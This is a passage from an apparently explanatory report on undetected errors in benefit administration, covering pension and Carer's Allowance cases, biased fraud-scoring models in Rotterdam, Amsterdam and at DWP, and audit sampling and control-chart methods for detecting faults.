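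The earliest error DWP had found by then dated from 1985. By March 2025 it had identified 130,948 underpayments totalling £804.7 million, according to its *State Pension underpayments* (2025).

Outsiders exposed the problem. From January 2020 Steve Webb, a former pensions minister, and Tanya Jefferies, a journalist at ThisIsMoney.co.uk, sent DWP examples of underpaid pensioners. They published an estimate of the total that May. In August, after scanning its records, DWP confirmed that there was a significant problem. The chair of the Public Accounts Committee said at a hearing (*Underpayments of the state pension*, 2021) that without Webb and Jefferies the National Audit Office would probably not have investigated, or not as soon.

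From 2009, DWP's quality checks on pensions looked at whether staff had handled a recent event correctly, such as a change of address. A checker could pass the change of address without noticing that the pension had been wrong for ten years. DWP also measured error by sampling, to find the largest losses. Spread evenly over 35 years, £804.7 million is about £23 million a year, or less than £2 a year for each of the 12.4 million people who draw a state pension. That was too little for the sampling to pick up, even though some people had lost more than £100,000.

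Another group of pensioners lost money although no official made a mistake. Until 2008, a wife whose husband reached pension age after her had to make a new claim to benefit from his contributions, and some wives never did. DWP excluded them from its correction exercise because officials had followed the rules. If they claim now, DWP will backdate the increase by only 12 months.

### Australia: the wrong fortnight

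Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a year's earnings over the whole year. Income apportionment, a separate and much older practice, spread the earnings on a single payslip over two benefit fortnights. Until December 2020 the law counted earnings in the fortnight when a person earned or received them, but payslips didn't always show which days the person had worked.

*Lessons in lawfulness*, by the Commonwealth Ombudsman (Anderson, 2023), gives the example of a casual worker whose 14-day payslip covers parts of two benefit fortnights. She earned A$1,120 in the first and A$280 in the second, but the payslip shows only the total of A$1,400. Staff divided this evenly over the 14 days, which put A$700 in each fortnight.

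The errors from apportionment could be almost invisible because they could cancel out. In the simplified Robodebt example, benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The worker should lose A$485 in the first fortnight and A$65 in the second, but under apportionment she loses A$275 in each. She gets A$210 too much and then A$210 too little, so the total reduction is A$550 under both methods. If her earnings in one fortnight fall below A$150, or are high enough to end her payment, the errors no longer cancel out and she can end up overpaid or underpaid.

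Anderson found that the practice had been unlawful since at least 2003. In October 2020 Senator Rex Patrick questioned its lawfulness at a parliamentary hearing, and in February 2021 a tribunal ordered the agency to recalculate two debts. Detection therefore took at least 17 years. The agency stopped apportioning new earnings less than six weeks after Patrick's question, but only because an unrelated change in the law took effect on 7 December 2020. It did not start pausing reviews and decisions about older earnings until July 2021.

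Anderson concluded that staff had misunderstood the law, whereas officials had started Robodebt knowing that it needed new legislation. An honest mistake may be harder to find, because people don't argue about a rule they all believe they understand. Robodebt left records of objections and withheld advice that an inquiry could trace.

The agencies were slow to tell others about the problem. The Ombudsman's office received complaints about delayed debt reviews from March 2021 and looked into some of them, but it did not learn until early 2023 that a legal problem was causing the delays. *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023) reports that by September 2023 the reviews had been waiting an average of 427 days, against a target of 49. In November 2023, two people were still serving prison sentences after prosecutions involving apportioned income.

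By August 2023 the agencies had identified about 108,000 cases that might be affected, mostly potential debts they had not yet assessed. The Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* cites a later departmental estimate of up to 5.3 million debts, held by 2.9 million people and worth A$4.3 billion, from a practice more than 30 years old.

The government decided not to recalculate the debts. A law that took effect in December 2025 retrospectively validated the old method, so people may still have to repay those based on it, according to Services Australia (2026). They can apply for a payment of up to A$600 for each affected debt. In June 2026 the High Court accepted the government's reading of the phrase "first earned, derived or received". The Department of Social Services kept the payment scheme open after the judgment.

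### Carer's Allowance: alerts without enough follow-up

Computers flagged many likely overpayments of Britain's Carer's Allowance, but officials did not act on about half of the warnings. The benefit pays £83.30 a week to someone who spends at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. A carer who earns more than £196 in a week, after tax and certain expenses, loses that week's entire payment.

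HMRC sends DWP alerts when payroll data suggest that a carer has earned too much to receive Carer's Allowance. The government-commissioned *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) reports that DWP examined only about half of these alerts from 2019 to 2024. An algorithm chose which alerts staff would examine, and its designers' main aim was to uncover as much overpayment as possible, not to stop debts while they were small.

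The delay could be expensive for the carer. Suppose a pay rise raises her earnings to £200 a week, £4 over the limit. If an official acts on the alert after four weeks, she owes £333.20. If no one looks at the alert for a year, she owes £4,331.60, although she has earned only £208 more than the rules allowed.

Having staff follow up every alert would have kept such debts small, but it would also have produced more mistaken debts, because the officials who examined alerts were using faulty guidance. The regulations allow DWP to average earnings that vary from week to week. In 2020 DWP issued guidance that restricted averaging so tightly that staff said it never or virtually never happened. Sayce found the guidance inconsistent with the regulations. A carer who earns £220 one week and £160 the next averages £190, which is under the limit. Without averaging, she loses £83.30 every other week,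 or £2,165.80 over a year.

DWP had known about the overpayments for a long time. In 2019 a parliamentary committee recommended changes, but DWP never made an overall plan to solve the problem. Over the next five years the number of people with a Carer's Allowance debt rose from 80,169 to 136,730. But the average new overpayment fell from £1,471 to £988, which suggests that DWP was catching them earlier. Sayce credits carers, carers' organisations, MPs and journalists with bringing the issue to public attention, and also mentions evidence from whistleblowers. The Centre for Care's *The Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (2025) gives particular credit to reporting by Patrick Butler of the Guardian.

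The government accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations fully or in part, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (2026). DWP is reassessing overpayments made between April 2015 and September 2025, as its *Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* explains. In its announcement, *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer’s Allowance*, DWP assures carers that the issue "doesn't affect many cases", though the reassessment will have to confirm this.

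### Were people slower than software?

| Case | First known error | Who brought it to light | Time to detection | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's benefits abroad | 1994 or 2012 | Appeal court rulings, then public exposure in 2019 | About 7 or 25 years | About 2,400 people |
| British state pensions | 1985 | Pensioners, a former minister and a journalist | About 35 years | 130,948 underpayments |
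| Australian income apportionment | 2003 or earlier | A senator and a tribunal | At least 17 years | Up to 2.9 million people |
| Carer's Allowance guidance | 2020 | Carers, campaigners and journalists, then an independent review | About 5 years | Not yet known |

Among the automated failures with a known time to detection, the longest took about 18 months to detect. This does not show that faults in software are found ten times faster, because Michigan's fraud system, for example, went live in 2013 and could not have contained an error from 1985. Some automated systems running now may have faults that no one will find for another 20 years.

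Manual errors also tend to build up more slowly, so they may take longer to harm enough people to prompt an inquiry. If the pension errors were spread evenly over 35 years, DWP made about 3,700 a year. Michigan's computer made wrong fraud findings at about five times that rate. An office that misread a rule for a month and then corrected itself would not appear in the table.

The cases show that a fault may not come to light soon even when a person handles every file. They also resemble the automated failures. In Norway, in Australia and in the Carer's Allowance guidance, staff shared one mistaken reading of the law, which is a common-cause error even though no program repeated it. Staff also checked decisions against that reading, as they did in Australia's unlawful jobseeker cancellations.

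The people affected also had little chance of noticing the errors. A pensioner could not see that a caseworker had forgotten to set a reminder, and a carer compared the earnings rules to "playing a game where only the other side knows the rules". Even complaints might not have exposed the pattern. If one wrong pension in a thousand had led to a usable warning, the rate used for complaints in the warning-time model, DWP would have received about 130 warnings over the years. But it had no process for assessing whether individual errors shared a cause, so it could have corrected each one separately.

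### Different officials, different answers

When officials decide similar cases differently, the inconsistency is evidence that some of them may be wrong, and software that applies one rule to every case doesn't produce it. If one Norwegian office stops a patient's sick pay during a trip to Sweden and another keeps paying a similar patient, anyone who sees both files will want to know which office is right. DWP and the tribunals also interpreted the averaging rules for carers in several ways, and decisions varied over time and between officials.

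Variation in decisions also meant that some people received what they were legally entitled to. But inconsistent decisions are easy to blame on individual carelessness, and noticing a wider problem requires seeing more than one of them, which claimants seldom do. According to Sayce, carers began speaking out and meeting each other, and realised that they were not alone.

### Repairing one file at a time

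DWP had no faulty program to fix, so it had to find and correct each underpaid pension separately. Its computers could list people who might be affected, such as those over 80, but staff then had to work out what each person was owed. The exercise involved about 878,000 checks, with some pensioners checked more than once for different errors. About 15% of all checks found an underpayment, compared with 37% of those on people over 80.

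DWP planned to put 544 staff on the work and finish by the end of 2023, but it didn't finish until March 2025. That was more than five years after Webb and Jefferies sent their first examples. The National Audit Office found that staff had made new errors in the first months of the correction, for the same reasons as before, and that DWP might have wrongly reassured some pensioners who rang to ask.

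Missing records make mistakes even harder to correct. DWP does not normally keep a pensioner's records for more than four years after she or her spouse dies, and in 2021 it expected that more than 15,000 of the people it had underpaid would never be traced or paid. Services Australia said it could not tell which past decisions involved apportionment without opening each file, and many files lack the payroll details needed to recalculate those decisions. A log of each calculation would have let the agency search for apportioned income.

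The underpayments continued after the pension exercise was complete. Financial Reporter's *DWP admits increase in error rates on state pensions* reports that DWP was underpaying six in every hundred state pension claims in 2024–25, up from five the year before. One of the main causes is a different error, in which parents, mostly mothers, are missing credits for years spent at home with children. According to the National Audit Office, DWP had set aside £1.2 billion to repay them but cut this to £29.8 million by March 2025. LCP's *Government ‘as good as gives up’ on mothers missing millions*, from the consultancy where Webb now works, attributes the cut mainly to a failed letter-writing campaign, which left DWP expecting to find far fewer of the women, though it still thinks the problem is as large as before.

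## How can a system's own data hide its errors?

DWP's pension files contained the evidence of its errors, but nobody put it together for decades. When an agency uses a statistical model to choose which claims to check, some of the evidence never reaches the files, because investigators record errors only in the claims they check. The agency then uses those records to judge the same model that selected the claims.

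### Errors among the claims nobody checks

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 500 are wrong. Its model flags 1,000, and investigators find that 200 of these are wrong. The agency knows that one flag in five was right, but it paid the unflagged claims without checking them, so it cannot tell from its records whether it missed 300 wrong claims or 3,000.

This is the selective labels problem. In machine learning, a label is the known outcome of a case, and the agency has labels only for the cases it selected. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem in 2017. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), they showed that outcomes which depend on past human decisions provide only limited evidence about what different decisions would have achieved. Medical researchers already knew of a closely related problem, verification bias, which arises when doctors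 establish the true diagnosis only for the patients they choose to test further.

Bail decisions are the usual example. A risk tool predicts whether a defendant will miss his trial, but *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a court can find this out only for defendants whom a judge released. A detained defendant might have behaved differently from a released one with the same record, because the judge may have detained him for something she saw in court that nobody wrote down. Child-abuse hotlines have the same gap, since the agency learns the outcome only if a worker decides to send an investigator.

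Statistical corrections usually require that everyone had some chance of being selected. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely a reasonable assumption here. If investigators never visit pensioners, reweighting the data from past visits will not reveal how often pensioners' claims are wrong.

Without assumptions, the agency in the example can say only that between 200 and 9,200 of its 10,000 claims are wrong. Checking a random sample of a few hundred unflagged claims would greatly narrow that range.

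### How six finds become 56

The problem gets worse when an agency also uses the errors it has found to decide where to look next. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and 5% of the claims in each are wrong. The agency has checked 100 claims in each group and happens to have found six wrong ones in A and four in B. It sends its next 100 checks to A because it found more errors there. It then finds about five more in A and none in B, where it checked nothing, so it sends the following 100 checks to A again.

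After ten rounds, the records show about 56 errors found in A and four in B. An official who reads only the totals will think A is 14 times as bad. That belief began with a difference of two, which chance easily produces, and no later check has tested it. An auditor who re-examined the 56 cases would find that all of them were real errors.

A gentler rule than this agency's crude one has the same weakness. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that tells police where to patrol. In its model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, and the chance of choosing a district is its share of the crimes recorded so far. The paper represents this as an urn with a red ball for each crime recorded in one district and a black ball for each in the other. The officer draws a ball, visits that district, puts the ball back, and adds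 another of the same colour if he finds a crime.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, the share of visits going to the red district eventually settles at a random value from the Beta(r, b) distribution, where r and b are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The crime rate does not appear in the formula, so the police will not learn that the districts are the same, even after years of patrols. With six red balls and four black balls at the start, the red district ends up with 60% of the visits on average and has about a three in four chance of getting more than half.

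If the rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends practically all his time in the second district, though this can take a very long time. In this model, the first district's count of recorded crimes grows as the second's raised to the power 10/11, so the second's count must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of the first to the second halves. An agency that sends every check to the district with the highest count reaches full concentration in one round.

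Residents' reports of crime don't depend on where the police go, so they weaken the feedback loop, though Ensign and colleagues found that they don't remove it. Tip-offs about benefit fraud might have a similar effect, as long as people don't just report the groups already under suspicion.

### Oakland's drug records

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) had already demonstrated the loop with real police records. They ran the algorithm from PredPol, a commercial policing program, on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on public-health data. The Markup (2021) reports that the algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. When Lum and Isaac simulated the extra crimes those patrols would discover, the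 predictions moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their urn model. The two districts with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When the simulation used only crimes that officers discovered themselves, it ended up sending every patrol to that district.

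None of these simulations used predictions that PredPol had made for a real police force. The company told Mic that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. That is a fair defence of the product, but by making it the company accepts that the mechanism is real. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and said that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or people chose the patrols. Perhaps the software added no bias there, or perhaps the people choosing patrols were already in a similar feedback loop.

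An inspector can reinforce her own mistaken suspicions without software. If she distrusts market traders, she will visit them often and find about as many errors as she would anywhere else. She will remember those errors but probably won't record how many traders had done nothing wrong. In an office with 40 inspectors, there may at least be 40 different hunches, so few groups escape attention altogether. A model trained on all their records, however, combines the hunches into a single pattern and applies it to everyone.

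### Counting finds per check

The first correction is to divide the number of cases found by the number of checks. The second is to select some checks without using the model. In the table, the agency draws 20 of each round's 100 checks at random, so about ten fall in each group, and the other 80 still go to group A.

| | Finds in A | Rate in A | Finds in B | Rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 of 100 | 6.0% | 4 of 100 | 4.0% |
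| After ten rounds, every check in A | 56 of 1,100 | 5.1% | 4 of 100 | 4.0% |
| After ten rounds, 20 checks a round at random | 51 of 1,000 | 5.1% | 9 of 200 | 4.5% |

Dividing finds by checks removes most of the apparent difference, so A looks slightly worse than B instead of 14 times as bad. But B's four finds in 100 checks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 10%. If the agency always chooses the group with the higher estimated rate, it will keep checking A, and without the random checks its estimate for B will never improve.

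Ensign and colleagues propose a version of the first correction. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two districts, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. This requires changing only the data that goes into the software. When they tried it on PredPol's algorithm, the predictions fluctuated around the correct ratio. The correction works only if officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. It fails if, for example, an investigator reads A's files more suspiciously than B's and so finds more per check in A.

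In the example, random checks find as many errors as targeted ones, because investigators find five wrong claims in 100 wherever they look. When the model is good, random checks find fewer. If 20% of flagged claims are wrong and 5% of claims overall, 100 checks on flagged claims will find 20 errors, while 80 of those and 20 random ones will find 17. The agency finds three fewer errors a round and investigates three more people whose claims are correct. But if B's true rate were 10%, an agency that checked only A would, without knowing it, find five fewer errors in every round than if it had checked B.

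### Refusals that pass for savings

Wrongly refused people can disappear from the data completely. Suppose the agency with 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrong, introduces a strict new check. It refuses 600 people, of whom 200 had wrong claims and 400 were entitled to the money. The caseload falls by 6%, spending falls too, and the share of wrong claims among those still in payment drops from 5% to 3.2%. An auditor who sampled those payments at random would confirm the improvement. The 400 people are not in her sample. (Indiana's falling caseloads could likewise have passed for success against fraud.)

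Refusals can also introduce errors into the next version of the model. If the agency counts every refusal as a fraud discovered and trains on the results, the 400 become examples of fraud, and the model will flag more people who resemble them. Appeals would correct some of the labels, but most people don't appeal. To find the other wrong labels, someone has to re-examine a random sample of refusals.

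### Rotterdam: scores without a test for bias

Rotterdam's model gave welfare recipients a risk score from 0 to 1, and the city called those with the highest scores to an interview. The city built a new model every year and always included the results of recent investigations, according to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms. This matches the A and B example to the extent that the earlier model had chosen the investigations.

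Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED used the city's model file and training data to compare the scores different people would get. Being a parent, a woman, young or not fluent in Dutch raised a person's score, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. Such comparisons can reveal unequal treatment without a random sample, but they can't show how many low-scoring recipients also had errors in their claims. The city could have learned that only by investigating some of them. The AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell looked at the system and called it essentially "random guessing".

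The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The city had paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked producing biased results. The city has not used the model since the beginning of 2022. It looked into an improved version but concluded that a suitable one was not currently possible.

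### Amsterdam: a bias that changed direction

Amsterdam tried much harder to avoid bias. Its Smart Check model scored new welfare applications on 15 characteristics, excluding gender, ethnicity and other protected traits, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* traces the attempt through documents and test results that the city supplied.

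Here too the training data came from past investigations. Caseworkers had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, but in ordinary work they flagged about 7% of recipients. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model had wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. Applicants with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationality. The city measured fairness by wrong flags as a share of all applicants in a group. This measure is practical because investigators have to check only the flagged cases to calculate it, while some other measures also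 require the number of innocent people the model did not flag.

The city then reweighted the training data, and most of the gap disappeared. From June to August 2023, it tried the new version on all incoming applications. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation found anything barely changed.

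Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. The old manual process had also wrongly investigated women more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, so the pilot may have reproduced a pattern in how Amsterdam's caseworkers judged applications, or in who was applying that summer. The city couldn't tell, because the model had completely replaced the manual process, leaving nothing to compare it with. Sending a random tenth of applications through the old process would have provided a comparison.

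The Municipality of Amsterdam had listed equal treatment among the pilot's advantages in its register entry, based on its earlier bias analysis, and had promised to decide afterwards whether the approach was better for residents. It decided that the approach wasn't better and shelved the system in late November 2023. The trial led to unnecessary investigations of some people, but it lasted three months and the city reviewed the results.

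### Universal Credit: a random sample, partly used

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. A model scores requests for fraud risk, and an official decides those it flags.

Unlike Rotterdam, DWP has a comparison sample. It sends officials some randomly chosen requests that the model considered low-risk, mixed in with the others. Officials see no score and are not told which requests the model picked, so they cannot simply defer to it. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that flagged requests turned out to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as those in a random sample combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If each group made up half the sample, the ratio could not exceed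 two, because half the sample would be flagged requests, so DWP presumably took the same fraction of each group.

A ratio of 2.9 suggests that the model is better than chance, but DWP did not publish the two rates used to calculate it. Officials might have refused 29% of flagged requests and 10% of the sample, or 2.9% and 1%. In the second case, 97 of every 100 people flagged would have done nothing wrong.

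DWP also compared groups of claimants. A figure of 2 in the table means twice as likely as the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood of refusal once flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (could be chance) |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

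The model clearly worked badly for people aged 55 to 65. It flagged them almost three times as often as other applicants, but officials then refused them much less often. Officials refused flagged non-UK nationals about as often as other flagged applicants, but this doesn't show that the model was accurate for them, because DWP counts a flag as correct whenever an official refuses the advance. If officials were more inclined to doubt foreign applicants, their refusals would make the model look accurate.

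Breaking the random sample down by nationality would show how often officials refuse foreign and British applicants whom the model had not flagged. DWP used the sample only for the overall ratio, and compared refusals between groups using only flagged requests. Age was the only characteristic protected by equality law that DWP could measure, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its questions about the others.

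### How DWP defends the model

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, because a person always makes the decision and a flag typically delays a legitimate advance by one day. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. An internal analysis from February 2024 had already found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis became public only because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. DWP agreed to publish such analyses after criticism from the Public Accounts Committee.

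The department's claims about savings are harder to assess. It says the model helped to more than halve advances fraud. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to MPs, its permanent secretary put this fraud at £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud might not have fallen at all. He explained that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme for advances and infers the level from its wider statistics. It does have such programmes for whole benefits, and the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) found that 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26 was subject to sampling.

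Schofield also wrote that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years because officials rejected about 7,000 requests. At the average advance of roughly £570, 7,000 refusals come to £4 million, so DWP seems to have counted every refusal as a saving. That total would include any advances wrongly refused to eligible people. They could appeal or apply again, and their main Universal Credit claims would continue, but they would have gone without the advance when they needed it.

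In August 2026 the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into the model without further action. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), DWP showed IMA staff confidential information that assured them nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Amsterdam's model did not use protected characteristics either, and its designers knew that other information could stand in for them.

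DWP is now testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* cites the Administrative Fairness Lab's finding that only 21% of such reviews find a payment error. Sarah Healey, the current permanent secretary, has said DWP will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. To find out, DWP will have to keep choosing some reviews without the model.

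## Which monitoring methods find errors, and how quickly?

If DWP keeps choosing some Universal Credit reviews without its model, it will have to decide how many. Too few will miss a rare fault, but each extra review takes up staff time and troubles a claimant who has probably done nothing wrong. Agencies can also look for errors by charting appeals, sorting complaints, comparing groups of claimants, or using software to scan published decisions. Each method works well for some faults and is nearly useless for others.

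### How many cases to audit

Suppose an agency carries out a random audit, and a fault affects a share p of all its decisions. The chance that a randomly drawn case is unaffected is 1 − p, so the chance that all m cases in a sample are unaffected is (1 − p)^m. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one affected case, that figure has to be 0.05 or less, which gives:

m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, an auditor must randomly sample 299 decisions if a fault affects 1% of them, and 2,995 if it affects 0.1%. A department that makes ten million decisions a year needs about the same sample as one that makes 50,000, so auditing a large automated system costs very little per decision.

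An auditor who checks ten cases a day will finish 299 in about 30 working days, and 2,995 in 300. She may well find an affected case sooner, because the average wait is 1/p cases, which is 100 cases, or ten days, for a fault that affects 1% of decisions. If she finds nothing wrong in 299 cases, any fault probably affects fewer than 1% of decisions, but one could still exist.

The formula assumes that she recognises every affected case she opens. If she recognises only a share s of them, ps replaces p, and the sample has to grow:

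| Share of decisions affected | She recognises all | She recognises half | She recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

An agency can estimate s, the share of affected cases an auditor recognises, by planting known errors in the sample, as it can with ordinary reviewers. Training an auditor to recognise all the affected cases instead of half halves the number of cases the auditor has to review.

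One wrong case may look like an isolated mistake. If a fault affects 1% of cases, an agency needs to sample about 630 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least three with the fault. When the fault is in software, one case may be enough, because an auditor can trace the wrong figure back to the calculation that produced it and then search for similar cases.

Severe decisions need their own sample because they are usually rare. Australia made about 36 unlawful cancellations a month in a system that managed more than 640,000 cases. An auditor sampling from all those cases would have had to check about 53,000 for a 95% chance of finding one. If she had sampled only cancellations for persistent failures, the first file would have revealed the error, provided she compared it with the current Act, because the system left out the required decision every time.

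### America's food-stamp audits

The United States has audited food stamps (SNAP) by random sample for decades. Every month, each state samples households that receive SNAP and, separately, decisions to refuse, suspend or end it. *Quality Control (QC) Reviews*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets the sample sizes. A state with at least 60,000 households on SNAP must review at least 2,400 of them a year, or 1,020 if it agrees not to dispute a bad result because of the sample size. A state that refuses or ends benefits at least 5,000 times a month must review 800 of those decisions a year, or 680 with the same agreement.

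By the formula above, 2,400 cases have a 95% chance of including at least one affected by a fault that occurs in one payment in 800. One month's 200 cases have the same chance only if the fault occurs in at least one payment in 67.

eCFR's *Performance Reporting System* bars people from reviewing a decision if they took part in it, discussed it with the staff who made it, or know the household. Federal staff then re-check some of the cases, normally at least 400 payments and 160 refusals or terminations in a large state. For households on SNAP, eCFR's *Review of active cases* requires the reviewer to read the file, interview the household (normally face to face), and confirm the facts with sources such as banks or employers if the household's documents aren't enough. A reviewer who did this in Ines's city would have asked what the nursery charged and found that the €60 fee was weekly.

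Reviews like this are expensive. If each one takes a working day, 2,400 reviews will occupy about 11 full-time staff for a year. Households must also cooperate or lose their benefits. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, by the American think tank CBPP, notes that a new law cuts the federal share of states' administrative costs from 50% to 25%, starting in October 2026. Those costs include work to reduce errors, so a state that does the same work will pay 50% more.

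The audits are also slow. States have at least 115 days after the end of the month to report their findings, according to CustomsMobile, a site that republishes federal regulations, so a wrong payment made on 1 October may not appear in a report until late February. The national figures take much longer. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) published the payment error rate for the year to September 2025 on 24 June 2026. The rate was 10.62%, counting both underpayments and overpayments.

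### What the audits find out about wrongful refusals

Reviewers check refusals much less thoroughly than payments. Under eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, the reviewer uses the file to check the reason the state gave, and may contact the household if the file doesn't settle the question. Suppose a mother sends her payslips, the state's scanner loses them, and the state refuses her for not sending them. The reviewer will find no payslips in the file and will probably judge the refusal correct.

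The results go into a case and procedural error rate, which is easy to misread because it doesn't only count wrong decisions. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a national rate of 44.5% for the 2023 financial year, but the decision was wrong in only 17% of cases. Many of the other errors concerned procedures, deadlines, or letters that were unclear or inaccurate. A bad letter can still do harm, because someone who can't tell why she lost her benefits will struggle to contest the decision.

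The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) seriously overstates how many people wrongly lost or were denied SNAP, because it treats the whole rate as wrongful refusals. It concludes that in 14 states this happened to more than half of eligible applicants and participants. But FRAC is right that the rate also leaves people out. If an applicant can't reach a caseworker for her required interview, the state can refuse her for missing it, and the audit will count the refusal as correct.

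Both samples leave out households whose benefits stopped because their approval period ran out, although failed renewals caused many of the losses in Indiana and in the Medicaid cases. They also leave out households under investigation for fraud, so a similar audit in Michigan could have missed people whom the computer wrongly flagged.

States now stand to lose much more money from payment errors than from wrongful refusals. States with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of their SNAP benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Wrongful refusals don't count towards that rate, so a state can lower it by calculating payments more carefully or by turning away households whose incomes are hard to verify.

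The national SNAP caseload fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) examines the concern that states cut off eligible households in response to the new penalty. CBPP reports that the fall in some states is larger than the law's other cuts to SNAP would explain. This is a reason to suspect that eligible households were cut off, but caseload figures can't show how many of the people who left were eligible. To find out, states would have to investigate refusals and missed renewals as thoroughly as they investigate payments.

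### Control charts and running totals

Random audits are slow to detect sudden changes. Factories have long used control charts to catch them, and an agency can use one for almost any figure it records every week.

Suppose an agency decides 100 appeals a week and usually reverses 20% of the decisions. The weekly reversal rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or four percentage points. A common rule is to investigate any week when the rate is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means above 32%.

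If a new fault raises the true reversal rate to 35%, about three weeks in four will be above the limit, and the chart will flag the change after 1.4 weeks on average. If the fault raises it only to 25%, about one week in 19 will be above the limit, so the average wait is 19 weeks. (These figures use the normal approximation.)

The chart is slow to reveal the smaller rise because it treats each week separately. Twelve weeks in a row at 26% would be extraordinary if the true rate were still 20%, but none of them would set off an alarm. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the evidence from week to week. To look for a rise from 20% to 25%, the agency subtracts the midpoint, 22.5, from each week's percentage and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

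S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − 22.5)

Here x_t is the reversal rate in week t, and S_t is the total after that week. If the agency investigates once the total passes 16, it might see this:

| Week | Reversal rate | Added to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 27% | +4.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 22% | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 28% | +5.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 24% | +1.5 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 26% | +3.5 | 17.0 |

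The alarm goes off in the sixth week, although no week came near 32%. On average, this method finds a rise to 25% in about seven weeks, compared with 19 for the ordinary chart. It is slightly slower to find a jump to 35%, taking about two weeks instead of 1.4, so an agency may want to use both.

### The cost of false alarms

With a limit of three standard deviations, the ordinary chart gives a false alarm about once in 14 years, and the cumulative-sum chart above gives them about as rarely. If the ordinary chart's limit were lowered to two standard deviations, or 28%, it would detect the rise to 25% in about four weeks but give a false alarm about every 44 weeks.

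One wasted investigation a year is acceptable. But if she keeps 50 such charts, for different regions and kinds of decision, she will get more than one false alarm a week, compared with one every 15 weeks at the stricter limit. If an analyst needs two days to investigate each, false alarms will take up more than two days of work a week, and staff who have investigated 40 of them will be less careful with the next alarm.

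Splitting the figures also makes each chart less sensitive. If the 100 appeals come from ten offices, ten from each, the three-standard-deviation limit for an office rises to 58%. A fault confined to one office could double that office's reversal rate and, in most weeks, not set off an alarm.

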